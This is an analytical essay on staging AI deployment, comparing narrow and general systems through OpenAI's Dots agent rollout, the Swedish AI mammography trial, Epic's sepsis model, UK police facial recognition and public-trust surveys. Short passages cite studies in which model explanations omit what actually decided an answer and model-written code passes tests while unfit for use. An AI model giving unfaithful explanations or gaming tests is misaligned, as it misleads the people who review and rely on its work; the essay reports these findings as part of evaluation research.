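Twin-engine airliners are a clear example of staging by operating domain. US rules long required most of them to stay within an hour's flight of an airport in case one engine failed. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow some to fly up to two hours away, and in 1988 up to three, if their engines had a good enough record. The aircraft did the same job and passengers boarded as before, but the routes became more demanding.

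Developers of driverless cars do something similar when they begin in cities with wide roads and good weather. OpenAI has considered the approach for general systems too. It said in its 2025 statement that if a future model's risks became unacceptable, it might deploy the model only in constrained environments or to trusted users. It might also release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. This last option is close to what Hassabis had in mind, because the public would get the products of a general system without access to the system.

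This kind of staging works only if the developer knows which conditions are easy and can keep the system within them. An airline knows how far its planes are from an airport. A company would find it harder to limit its chatbot to easy conversations, because a user who starts by asking for a recipe may go on to describe chest pains.

### What a stage should achieve

Advocates of staged deployment expect it to limit harm, produce information, give society time to adapt, and build competent institutions. Each effect depends on certain conditions, and a stage can have one effect without the others.

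Restricting a system to fewer people limits harm when the harm depends on how widely the system is used. If an assistant gives one patient in a thousand bad advice, restricting it to 1% of patients prevents about 99% of the harm. But restricting the audience achieves much less when a single user can do great damage, for instance by using a model to write malicious software that spreads by itself. In that case, who the users are and what the system can do matter more than the number of users. Staging by task helps here, because a program that only reads mammograms cannot write software.

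A stage produces information only if problems occur during it, someone notices and reports them, and the developer responds. The users and conditions must also resemble those of the next stage. These requirements can conflict with limiting harm. Suppose an assistant has a fault that affects one user in 10,000. In a trial with 1,000 users, the chance that anyone encounters it is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. Among 100,000 users, about ten would encounter it, which is probably enough for the developer to find it if they report it, but only after it has affected them. Slow harms are difficult to find at any scale. If doctors gradually lose the ability to read mammograms because a program does it for them, a six-month trial will not show it.

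Society can adapt to AI if people can tell what is coming, can do something useful about it, and have enough time to do it. A school that sees students using a weak chatbot for essays can change how it sets exams before a stronger one arrives. A weakness of staging by task is that it may give most people little practice in living with AI. Hassabis told Abram that more than three million scientists use AlphaFold, but Abram observed that such tools are invisible to most people, even though a decade of them might cure diseases. Chatbots give millions of people that practice, which is an advantage of OpenAI's approach. But if stronger chatbots arrive every few months, the school may have to change its exams again before it has finished the last change.

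Institutions become more competent if they do real work during the stage. A regulator that tests AI systems that read mammograms, investigates their mistakes and sometimes refuses approval will gain experienced staff and better procedures. It will learn little if it only receives a summary from the seller, however long the stage lasts. The regulator also needs access to the system, legal powers and a budget. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that the world's institutions would need more capabilities and experience to be ready for complex decisions about AGI. They will gain these during a stage only if somebody funds them and gives them cases to decide.

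### Telling a stage from a product launch

Companies often release products gradually for reasons unrelated to safety. They may be short of servers, or want to give new features to higher-paying customers first. Four tests help distinguish a real stage from an ordinary launch.

- **Did someone fix a criterion in advance?** To approve flights up to three hours from an airport, the FAA looked for no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. A company that decides afterwards what counts as a good result can always find one.
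- **Was exposure limited?** The developer should be able to say who or what the restriction protects. A waiting list of a million people that empties in a week protects hardly anyone.
- **Could the developer reverse the step?** A company can switch off a system that runs on its own servers. When OpenAI published GPT-2, anyone could download a copy, and it could not have taken those copies back.
- **Did someone other than the seller judge the results?** The seller loses money if the next stage is late, so it has a reason to read unclear results favorably. GPT-2's outside partners studied the model, but OpenAI made the decision to publish it.

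A launch that fails some of these tests can still be useful. But without a criterion or an outside judge, the public learns little from a good outcome, because the company might have gone ahead whatever the outcome.

### OpenAI's Dots agents

Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. For example, a user can tell a dot to watch an internet bill and look for a better deal if the price rises. Dots are general and highly autonomous, so anyone who wants narrow systems deployed first would put them near the end of the sequence.

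OpenAI launched its Dots agents on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that personal accounts needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On November 20, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) described a test that month with selected subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. On December 2, OpenAI opened the agents to all Plus subscribers, made them available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area for the first time, and switched them on by default for its Enterprise customers, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In form, this was staging by audience, with subscribers to the more expensive plan getting access first.

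OpenAI did name a condition for the wider release in advance, but it was about cost. About a month beforehand, Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, said that bringing Dots to a mass audience would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now says it has achieved this, and that its work with Pro users made Dots more reliable and capable. Reliability matters for safety, since an unreliable agent might buy the wrong thing or email the wrong person. But OpenAI gave reporters no reliability figure and no threshold that Dots had to reach.

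The high price and the small test in November limited exposure, but anyone willing to pay could join, and Dots could take the same sorts of action for Pro users as they now can for Plus users. The price also did not protect people who had not signed up but received emails from a Dot.

It also affected what OpenAI could learn. The company described its Pro users to reporters as power users and eager early adopters. Such people may notice mistakes sooner than a typical Plus subscriber, so a low rate of serious problems among them might not hold for everyone else. The system also changed between September and December. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, its top model at launch, so some of what it learned from Pro users in the first weeks may not apply to the Dots that Plus subscribers received.

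Dots do better on reversal because they run inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI can withdraw them at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes limits that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts, and US subscribers can approve purchases. These safeguards matter because withdrawing dots would not undo what they had already done, such as sending emails.

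OpenAI itself judged whether Dots were ready. There is some outside scrutiny in the UK. According to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced on December 2 that OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring. The ICO had announced a similar arrangement for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in November. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the purpose is to scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. This could help the regulator build expertise, and the companies still have to obey data protection law. But the monitoring of Dots started with the wider release, so it could not have informed the decision to go ahead.

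The release of Dots was therefore closer to a product launch than to a real stage, even though it was gradual and reversible. Fairly small changes could have made the nine weeks between the two releases a real stage. In September, OpenAI could have published the highest rate of unwanted purchases and misdirected emails it would accept before admitting Plus subscribers, and asked an outside auditor to count them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

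## Why a single task is easier to verify

Premise 2 claims that developers and outside testers can verify narrow systems sooner than general ones. The main reason to believe it is that, for a single task, people usually agree on how to tell a right answer from a wrong one. An auditor could work out how often Dots buy the wrong thing, for example, because people can usually agree on whether a purchase was a mistake. It would be harder to produce an error rate for the emails Dots write, because an email can be accurate but tactless, or omit the one fact its reader needed, and two people may disagree about whether it was any good.

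Relins and Birks argue that accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability, four concerns that run through official guidance on AI, are all much easier to deal with when a system does one job. Their examples come from policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Accuracy

Developers of a face-matching program, like those of a mammogram reader, need labelled examples to train it, so they do much of the work of testing the program while building it.

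A police force that asks a general-purpose model to summarize witness statements can skip that work, but it also has no settled standard to test the summaries against. Many different summaries of one statement would be acceptable, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out that the witness was not wearing her glasses. Automatic checks are of limited help. Relins and Birks cite a study by Rein (2025) in which models wrote software that had to pass a set of tests, and much of the software that passed was still unfit for use.

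They conclude that nobody can quantify accuracy over unbounded outputs. This is true of a model as a whole, but accuracy on a single use can be measured. The police force could take 500 witness statements, have detectives list the facts that a summary of each must contain, and count how many the model omits or gets wrong. This would give a real error rate, but only for summaries of witness statements, and the detectives would have had to define the task first, just as the developers of a narrow system do.

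### Bias

Once testers can count errors, they can count them separately for women and men, or for different ethnic groups. If they find a gap, the developers can look for its cause in the training data and try to correct it.

Bias in prose is harder to count. Relins and Birks imagine a model that describes one ethnic group's behavior as "aggressive" and the same behavior in another group as "distressed". Someone would have to read the reports closely to notice, and a police force might produce thousands of them. Standard tests can also miss the problem. Relins and Birks cite Bai and colleagues (2025) as finding that models that passed tests of explicit bias still associated race with criminality and weapons when tested indirectly.

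Such studies also show that researchers can measure some bias in general-purpose models. A tester could give a model pairs of case files that differ only in the suspect's ethnicity, ask for a yes-or-no decision on each, and compare the answers. As with accuracy, this works by temporarily giving an open-ended system a fixed task. The tester would learn little about bias in the wording of the model's reports, and would have to repeat the test for each new version.

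### Explainability

With a narrow system, testers can vary the input and see what changes the output. For example, they could cover parts of a mammogram one at a time to find out which part raises the program's estimate. If that part is a label that one hospital prints on its images, the developers know the program has learned something irrelevant. For some tasks, they can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough for people to read.

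General-purpose models are much larger, and their vendors rarely disclose how the models work. The models will explain any answer on request, but Relins and Birks cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which such explanations often omitted what had determined the answer. An officer who reads a model's reasons for calling a suspect dangerous cannot tell whether those reasons led to the answer.

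The narrow system's advantage is probably smaller for explanations than for accuracy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) points out that most explanations of a trained model are approximations that software computes afterwards. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

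### Accountability and human review

A face-matching program gives an officer a list of possible matches, and the officer decides what to do with it. If police arrest the wrong person, investigators can say what the program contributed and who acted on it. Relins and Birks think human review works in such cases because the officer adds information the program lacks, rather than repeating its work. She may know, for example, that the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime.

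A general-purpose model often does analysis that the reviewer would otherwise do. Suppose it summarizes 300 pages of interviews for a detective. If the summary leaves out an alibi, she can reliably find the omission only by reading the interviews, and then the summary has saved her little time. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time savings and meaningful oversight. They add that fluent prose is persuasive in itself. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

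The argument applies best to summaries, where the worst error may be an omission. It is weaker where checking an answer is quicker than producing it. For example, a detective can confirm in a minute that a quotation appears on the page the model cites. She could also check one summary in 20 thoroughly. This would take a modest amount of time and let her force estimate the error rate, but it would not catch mistakes in the other 19.

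Human review of narrow systems is also less reliable than Relins and Birks suggest. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the drop in a clinic might be smaller. Even so, the drop occurred on a task where the radiologists only had to check a single category against an image in front of them.

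### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening program shows what verifying a narrow system can involve. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. That left 52,872 women in the standard screening group and 53,043 in the AI group (ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group, while in the AI group a program determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas.

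The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers. The researchers decided in advance that the AI group could do up to 20% worse before they would count the program as inferior, and the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) had to stay below that limit.

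| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. The program still passed the test because 18% is below the 20% limit. According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower in the AI group.

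Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, about 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Radiologists in the other group would presumably have found some of the remaining additional cancers at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would have led to unnecessary treatment. The trial showed that radiologists with the program found more cancers with less work and no more false alarms, but it did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

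It also left open whether radiologists who use AI get worse at reading mammograms without it. Sánchez reports a study of four Polish centers that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the centers found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so other changes over those months could explain the drop.

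Other clinics cannot assume they would get the same results as the Swedish trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares that trial with two other prospective studies. One tested AI as a replacement for one of two radiologists, and the other added AI to the work of a single radiologist. The review calculates a combined effect on cancer detection but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the benefit depends on the AI tool and on how a clinic integrates it into screening.

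### What a trial of a chatbot would have to measure

A health service that wanted a similar trial of a general chatbot could start by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its doctors. The first difficulty would be choosing the main outcome, because doctors might use the chatbot to write letters, check whether two drugs interact, summarize a patient's history or suggest a diagnosis. For each use, the researchers would need a definition of error, a way to check whether one had occurred, and enough time for mistakes to show, which may happen within hours for a wrong dose but can take two years for a missed cancer.

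The researchers would also need enough patients. The Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women partly because interval cancers affected fewer than two in 1,000. The chatbot might cause several kinds of rare but serious harm, and each would need a similarly large sample. The researchers' list of uses would also be incomplete, because doctors would think of new ones during the trial.

Evaluators could instead ignore individual uses and compare overall results, such as deaths, readmissions and doctors' working hours, between hospitals with and without the chatbot. This would answer a question that hospital managers have. But a large benefit from one use could hide harm from another, and the result would depend on what doctors used the chatbot for during the comparison. If they later asked it about doses more often, the average might no longer hold.

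It would also be hard to know which uses matter most. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. The researchers would have to follow the chatbot's text through the organization to find out what decisions it affected.

Finally, almost five years passed between the first woman's enrollment in the Swedish trial and the publication of the final results. A chatbot's vendor would probably replace the underlying model several times in that period. The hospitals could insist on keeping the original version, but they would then have good evidence about an outdated model. The makers of mammogram readers update their products too, so narrow systems only partly avoid this problem.

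### Two narrow systems that failed

Critics of premise 2 can point out that hospitals and police forces have used very poor narrow systems for years. One predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the program in 2018, and Sánchez notes that hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently.

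*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the program on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the program missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

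The study also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The program scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The program had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed.

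UK police use face-matching software in the Police National Database to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports around 25,000 searches a month. If the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches.

The facial recognition system was much less reliable when the person was not in the database. At one of the lower settings tested, it wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

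*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. They ordered forces to use a stricter setting, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. After forces complained, the chiefs reversed the order a month later. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many innocent people they had questioned.

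Officers were supposed to catch the facial recognition software's mistakes. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead that needed further evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In some cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results.

### Did the fixed task expose the failures?

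Advocates of narrow systems can reply that people know about these failures because each program had one task. Researchers could look up which patients had developed sepsis. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) could follow an international standard when it tested the face-matching software. No one could produce comparable figures for everything that officers might ask a chatbot. Relins and Birks accept that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice. They claim only that a single task makes the problems easier to find and correct.

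The later history of Epic's program supports this. The company released a second version in 2022 that addressed criticisms of the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits. The second version did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, but most of its alerts were still false.

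Tests can also lead a police force to suspend a system. After receiving one study of its software, Essex Police (2026) paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, and waited for the findings of another study.

A fixed task makes testing possible, but somebody still has to do the test. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) describes a simple check of Geolitica, a program that predicted where and when crimes would happen. Reporters compared 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports, and fewer than 100 matched. Any police department that used Geolitica could have made the same comparison, but according to Al-Sibai's *Minority Report*, Plainfield was the only one of 38 departments willing to give the reporters data.

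Regulators may not see the results either. The Information Commissioner's Office said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs did. Customers may also keep using a system after it fails. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organizations were still using Epic's first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. By then 731 hospitals were using the second version, although nobody had yet published an independent test of it across several health systems.

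People can also disagree about what the fixed task is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version against three official definitions of sepsis and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Sometimes developers choose the wrong task. Sánchez describes a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It predicted cost well, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients who needed the care.

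Results from one hospital may not hold at the next, even when the program and task are the same, although Relins and Birks argue that findings about a narrow system carry over from one deployment to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. With the second version, catching 60% of cases would have required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another.

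The reply therefore successfully defends premise 2, which is only that testers *can* verify narrow systems sooner. It does not show that the narrow systems already in use deserve confidence. A government that wanted to build public trust on them would have to require independent tests before deployment, probably at several sites, and publish the results. The UK has taken a step in that direction for police technology. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced plans for an independent watchdog.

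### Testing a general model one use at a time

Another objection is that nobody has to verify a general-purpose model for every possible use. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis can test the model on diagnosis. Sánchez reports a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues that tested GPT-4 this way. Fifty doctors worked through written descriptions of difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Experts scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

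The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial ruled out a large benefit for these doctors on these cases but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so someone who had tested only the model would have expected it to help doctors a great deal.

The trial shows that researchers can grade open-ended answers if they agree on a scoring guide and pay experts to apply it. But it involved no real patients and covered only six cases. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so a hospital choosing a model in December 2026 would need a new trial.

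A second trial in Sánchez's review tested whether doctors notice a general model's mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The doctors were free to ignore the model, but those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The result fits Relins and Birks's argument about human review. Sánchez hypothesizes that a radiologist can check a marked area on a mammogram with little effort, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this hypothesis.

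For any one use, a general-purpose model may be about as easy to verify as a narrow system, especially if it is packaged in a way that prevents other uses. But testing that one use leaves the model's other uses untested. A good trial of a mammogram reader covers everything the program does, while the trial of GPT-4 covered only one thing that doctors might do with it. A doctor with access could also have asked it about drug doses.

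Testing many uses separately is possible but takes a lot of work. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview with a consultant on underwater vehicles whose customer wanted one-button autonomous operation. The consultant said the project would have to be broken into 250 testable parts. A hospital would face a similar job if it wanted to approve a chatbot for everything its staff do.

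### The proposed pause in policing

The pause Relins and Birks propose would last until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks and know how general-purpose models perform on them. An independent body would decide when the evidence is good enough. It could approve particular uses, require new tests when a model changes, and withdraw approval. Police forces, vendors and the government would have no control over its findings, because all three benefit from a favorable result.

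The argument for testing first is that organizations find it hard to give up a system once they depend on it. Staff get used to it, and managers have already promised savings. Some hospitals kept Epic's first version, which suggests that this concern is realistic and applies to narrow systems too.

The proposal assumes that general-purpose models can be tested one use at a time. Relins and Birks call the standard for ending the pause achievable, so they think these models can be verified but have not been yet. They also admit that police will often have no narrow alternative, because the data may not exist or the tool would cost too much to build. For example, no established narrow program summarizes witness statements, so officers would have to keep doing that themselves during the pause.

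Researchers can learn something about how a model performs in police work before police are allowed to use it. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, nine hospitals in Massachusetts and the surrounding region ran Epic's second version on all their adult patients for almost six months, without showing doctors the scores, before deciding whether to adopt it. A police force could likewise have a model summarize real witness statements and compare the results with officers' own summaries, while investigators continued to use only the officers' summaries. To find out how officers respond to the model's mistakes, researchers would then need a separate trial using old or invented cases, like the trials with doctors.

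## Whether narrow systems win trust faster

Premise 3 claims that the public and institutions gain confidence in narrow systems when those systems pass verification and then work well. This is a reason to deploy narrow systems first only if they earn that confidence faster than general systems would.

"Faster" could mean per year, per user or per unit of evidence. Suppose a hospital introduces a mammogram reader and a chatbot on the same day. The mammogram reader has won trust faster per year if more patients trust it than the chatbot two years later. It has done so per user if having one mammogram read reassures a typical patient more than one conversation with the chatbot does, and per unit of evidence if researchers show people equally good test results for both systems and the mammogram reader's results persuade more of them.

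Advocates of delaying general systems need trust to grow quickly, because people lose benefits for every year of delay. But an advertising campaign could also make trust grow quickly, so trust gained per unit of evidence is a better measure of whether that trust is warranted. A system that reassures everyone who tries it gains a lot of trust per user, but little per year if few people can try it.

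### Opinions about separate uses

Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 how much of a role AI should play in ten areas. About 2,500 people answered each question.

| Use of AI | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% |
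| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

Most of the popular uses have results that somebody can check, which seems to favor premise 3. But selecting jurors and judging whether two people could fall in love are also single tasks, and few respondents wanted AI to do much of either. The questions also didn't specify the kind of system, so someone who approved of AI for developing medicines might have been thinking of AlphaFold or of ChatGPT.

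A meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan, covering more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, suggests another explanation. People tended to prefer AI to humans when they thought it was more capable and the task, such as predicting a product's sales, did not require personalization. This fits the table better than narrowness does, because a weather forecast is the same for everyone in town, while religious advice has to suit the person who asked for it.

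Of two other questions in the 2025 survey, one happens to involve a narrow system and the other a chatbot. Asked to imagine learning that an AI program would decide their loan application, 57% of people said they would feel more negative about applying. 41% said they would feel worse about a customer service experience if they discovered that the helpful representative was an AI chatbot. The loan program has the narrower job but more power over the customer, so the two results are not directly comparable. They do show that many people dislike some narrow systems.

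Supporting a role for AI is also different from being willing to depend on it. In one half of the sample, 66% wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing medicines. In the other half, 45% said they would feel worse about a promising treatment if they learned that AI had recommended it, and only 13% said they would feel better.

People can also trust a general system to different degrees for different tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that they had no single level of trust in it. A general system might therefore win trust one task at a time, much as a collection of narrow systems would.

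### Experiments with specialist labels

Experiments can isolate the effect of narrowness better than these surveys, because researchers can present the same system to some people as a specialist and to others as a generalist. Koh and Sundar (2010), in *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents*, had 124 people shop for wine on a website built for the experiment. They labeled the software that recommended wines a "wine agent" for some people and an "e-agent" for others, and varied the labels of the website and the computer in the same way. *The Trustworthiness of Voice Assistants in the Context of Healthcare*, a later study, reports that only the labels differed, that people trusted the specialists more, and that the agent's label had the strongest effect.

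This is direct evidence that people trust specialists more, but not that the trust is warranted. The wine agent was no better than the e-agent, so the label alone raised trust. In another wine-shopping experiment, with 140 people, Koh and Sundar tested whether specialist labels make people process information less carefully (*Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, 2010). If they do, a company could gain trust by labeling its chatbot a specialist.

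The voice-assistant study tried something similar with 40 participants, nearly all of them students. An Amazon Echo asked them about their sexual health after introducing itself as either a specialized or a general tool. On a five-point scale, participants rated the specialist's trustworthiness 3.2 on average and the generalist's 2.6, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). But they did not rate the specialist as significantly more expert, so the labels may not have worked as intended.

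The researchers then regrouped the participants by how expert they had found the device, and the difference became significant. This second result is much weaker evidence because the new groups were not randomly assigned, and people who trusted the device for some other reason may also have rated it as more expert.

The largest of these experiments found no advantage for the specialist system. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to read health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They described the AI nurse as a custom-trained system that used medical data, and ChatGPT as a general system not built for clinical use. Participants read about people with high cholesterol, with chest discomfort, and considering egg freezing. The table gives the average ratings for the first two cases.

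| Source of the advice | Credibility (1 to 5) | Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

The AI nurse scored slightly lower than ChatGPT on both questions, but neither difference was statistically significant. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common expectations scored 3.46 for credibility, compared with 3.12 for accurate advice that went against them. Landrum told PsyPost (*People trust human nurses more than AI*) that simply labeling something a specialized health tool did not make people trust it more than ChatGPT.

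ChatGPT's familiarity may have cancelled out a real benefit of specialization, since nobody had used this AI nurse before. The AI nurse was also a generative system trained for medicine, so it may not be narrow in the sense of premise 1. A comparison between an unknown general chatbot and a purpose-built program might turn out differently.

Marketing research offers some support for describing AI as task-specific. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans* reports four experiments on advertisements that present AI as better than people. Such claims can make consumers anxious about human identity, and the article advises companies to describe their AI as task-specific and non-conscious. Because this advice combines two descriptions, it is unclear how much reassurance comes from calling the AI task-specific.

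So far, the label experiments show only that a specialist label sometimes makes a good first impression, because participants never saw a record of the system's right and wrong answers. A better test of premise 3 would show two groups the same record, such as 95 correct answers out of 100, and tell one group that the system does only this task. If trust rose more in that group, narrowness would have increased the trust gained from the same evidence.

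### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a hard case for premise 3. They are narrow by the usual definition, the public can ride in them, and Waymo, the largest US operator, has reported that its cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. If a good record earns trust, it should have begun to do so here.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed US drivers about self-driving cars for years. The figures below come from Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) and CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025).

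| Year | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 75% | 19% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Fear declined between 2017 and 2025, but so did the share of drivers who would trust the car. The decline in fear was also uneven, with only 55% afraid in 2022. The figures from 2023 onwards suggest that the public was slowly becoming more accepting, but including 2022 shows a sharp loss of confidence followed by a partial recovery.

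Other surveys also show little progress. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 13% of Americans thought fully driverless vehicles were the safest option on the road, down from 18% in 2018. Over the same period, though, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%.

The research firm J.D. Power scores confidence in automated vehicles from 0 to 100. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that the 2026 score was 39, the same as two years earlier, although the share of people who could correctly define full automation had risen from 43% to 58%. The article concludes that knowledge does not produce trust. But someone can know what a driverless car is without knowing how often it crashes, so this result doesn't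 show how people would respond to the safety record.

Some people object to driverless cars for reasons unrelated to safety. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don’t Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) describes an analysis of a 2021 survey in which most people worried that the cars would eliminate jobs, and many worried that they could worsen income inequality. A perfect safety record might increase these worries, because it would speed up the replacement of human drivers.

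Limiting the conditions in which a system operates could win over some people who wouldn't trust it in all conditions. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 US adults about driverless taxis, and 29% said they would be comfortable riding in one only in good weather. Another 11% would be comfortable in any conditions, but 53% would not be comfortable under any circumstances.

### Riders and non-riders

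People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Overall, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable. But *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders.

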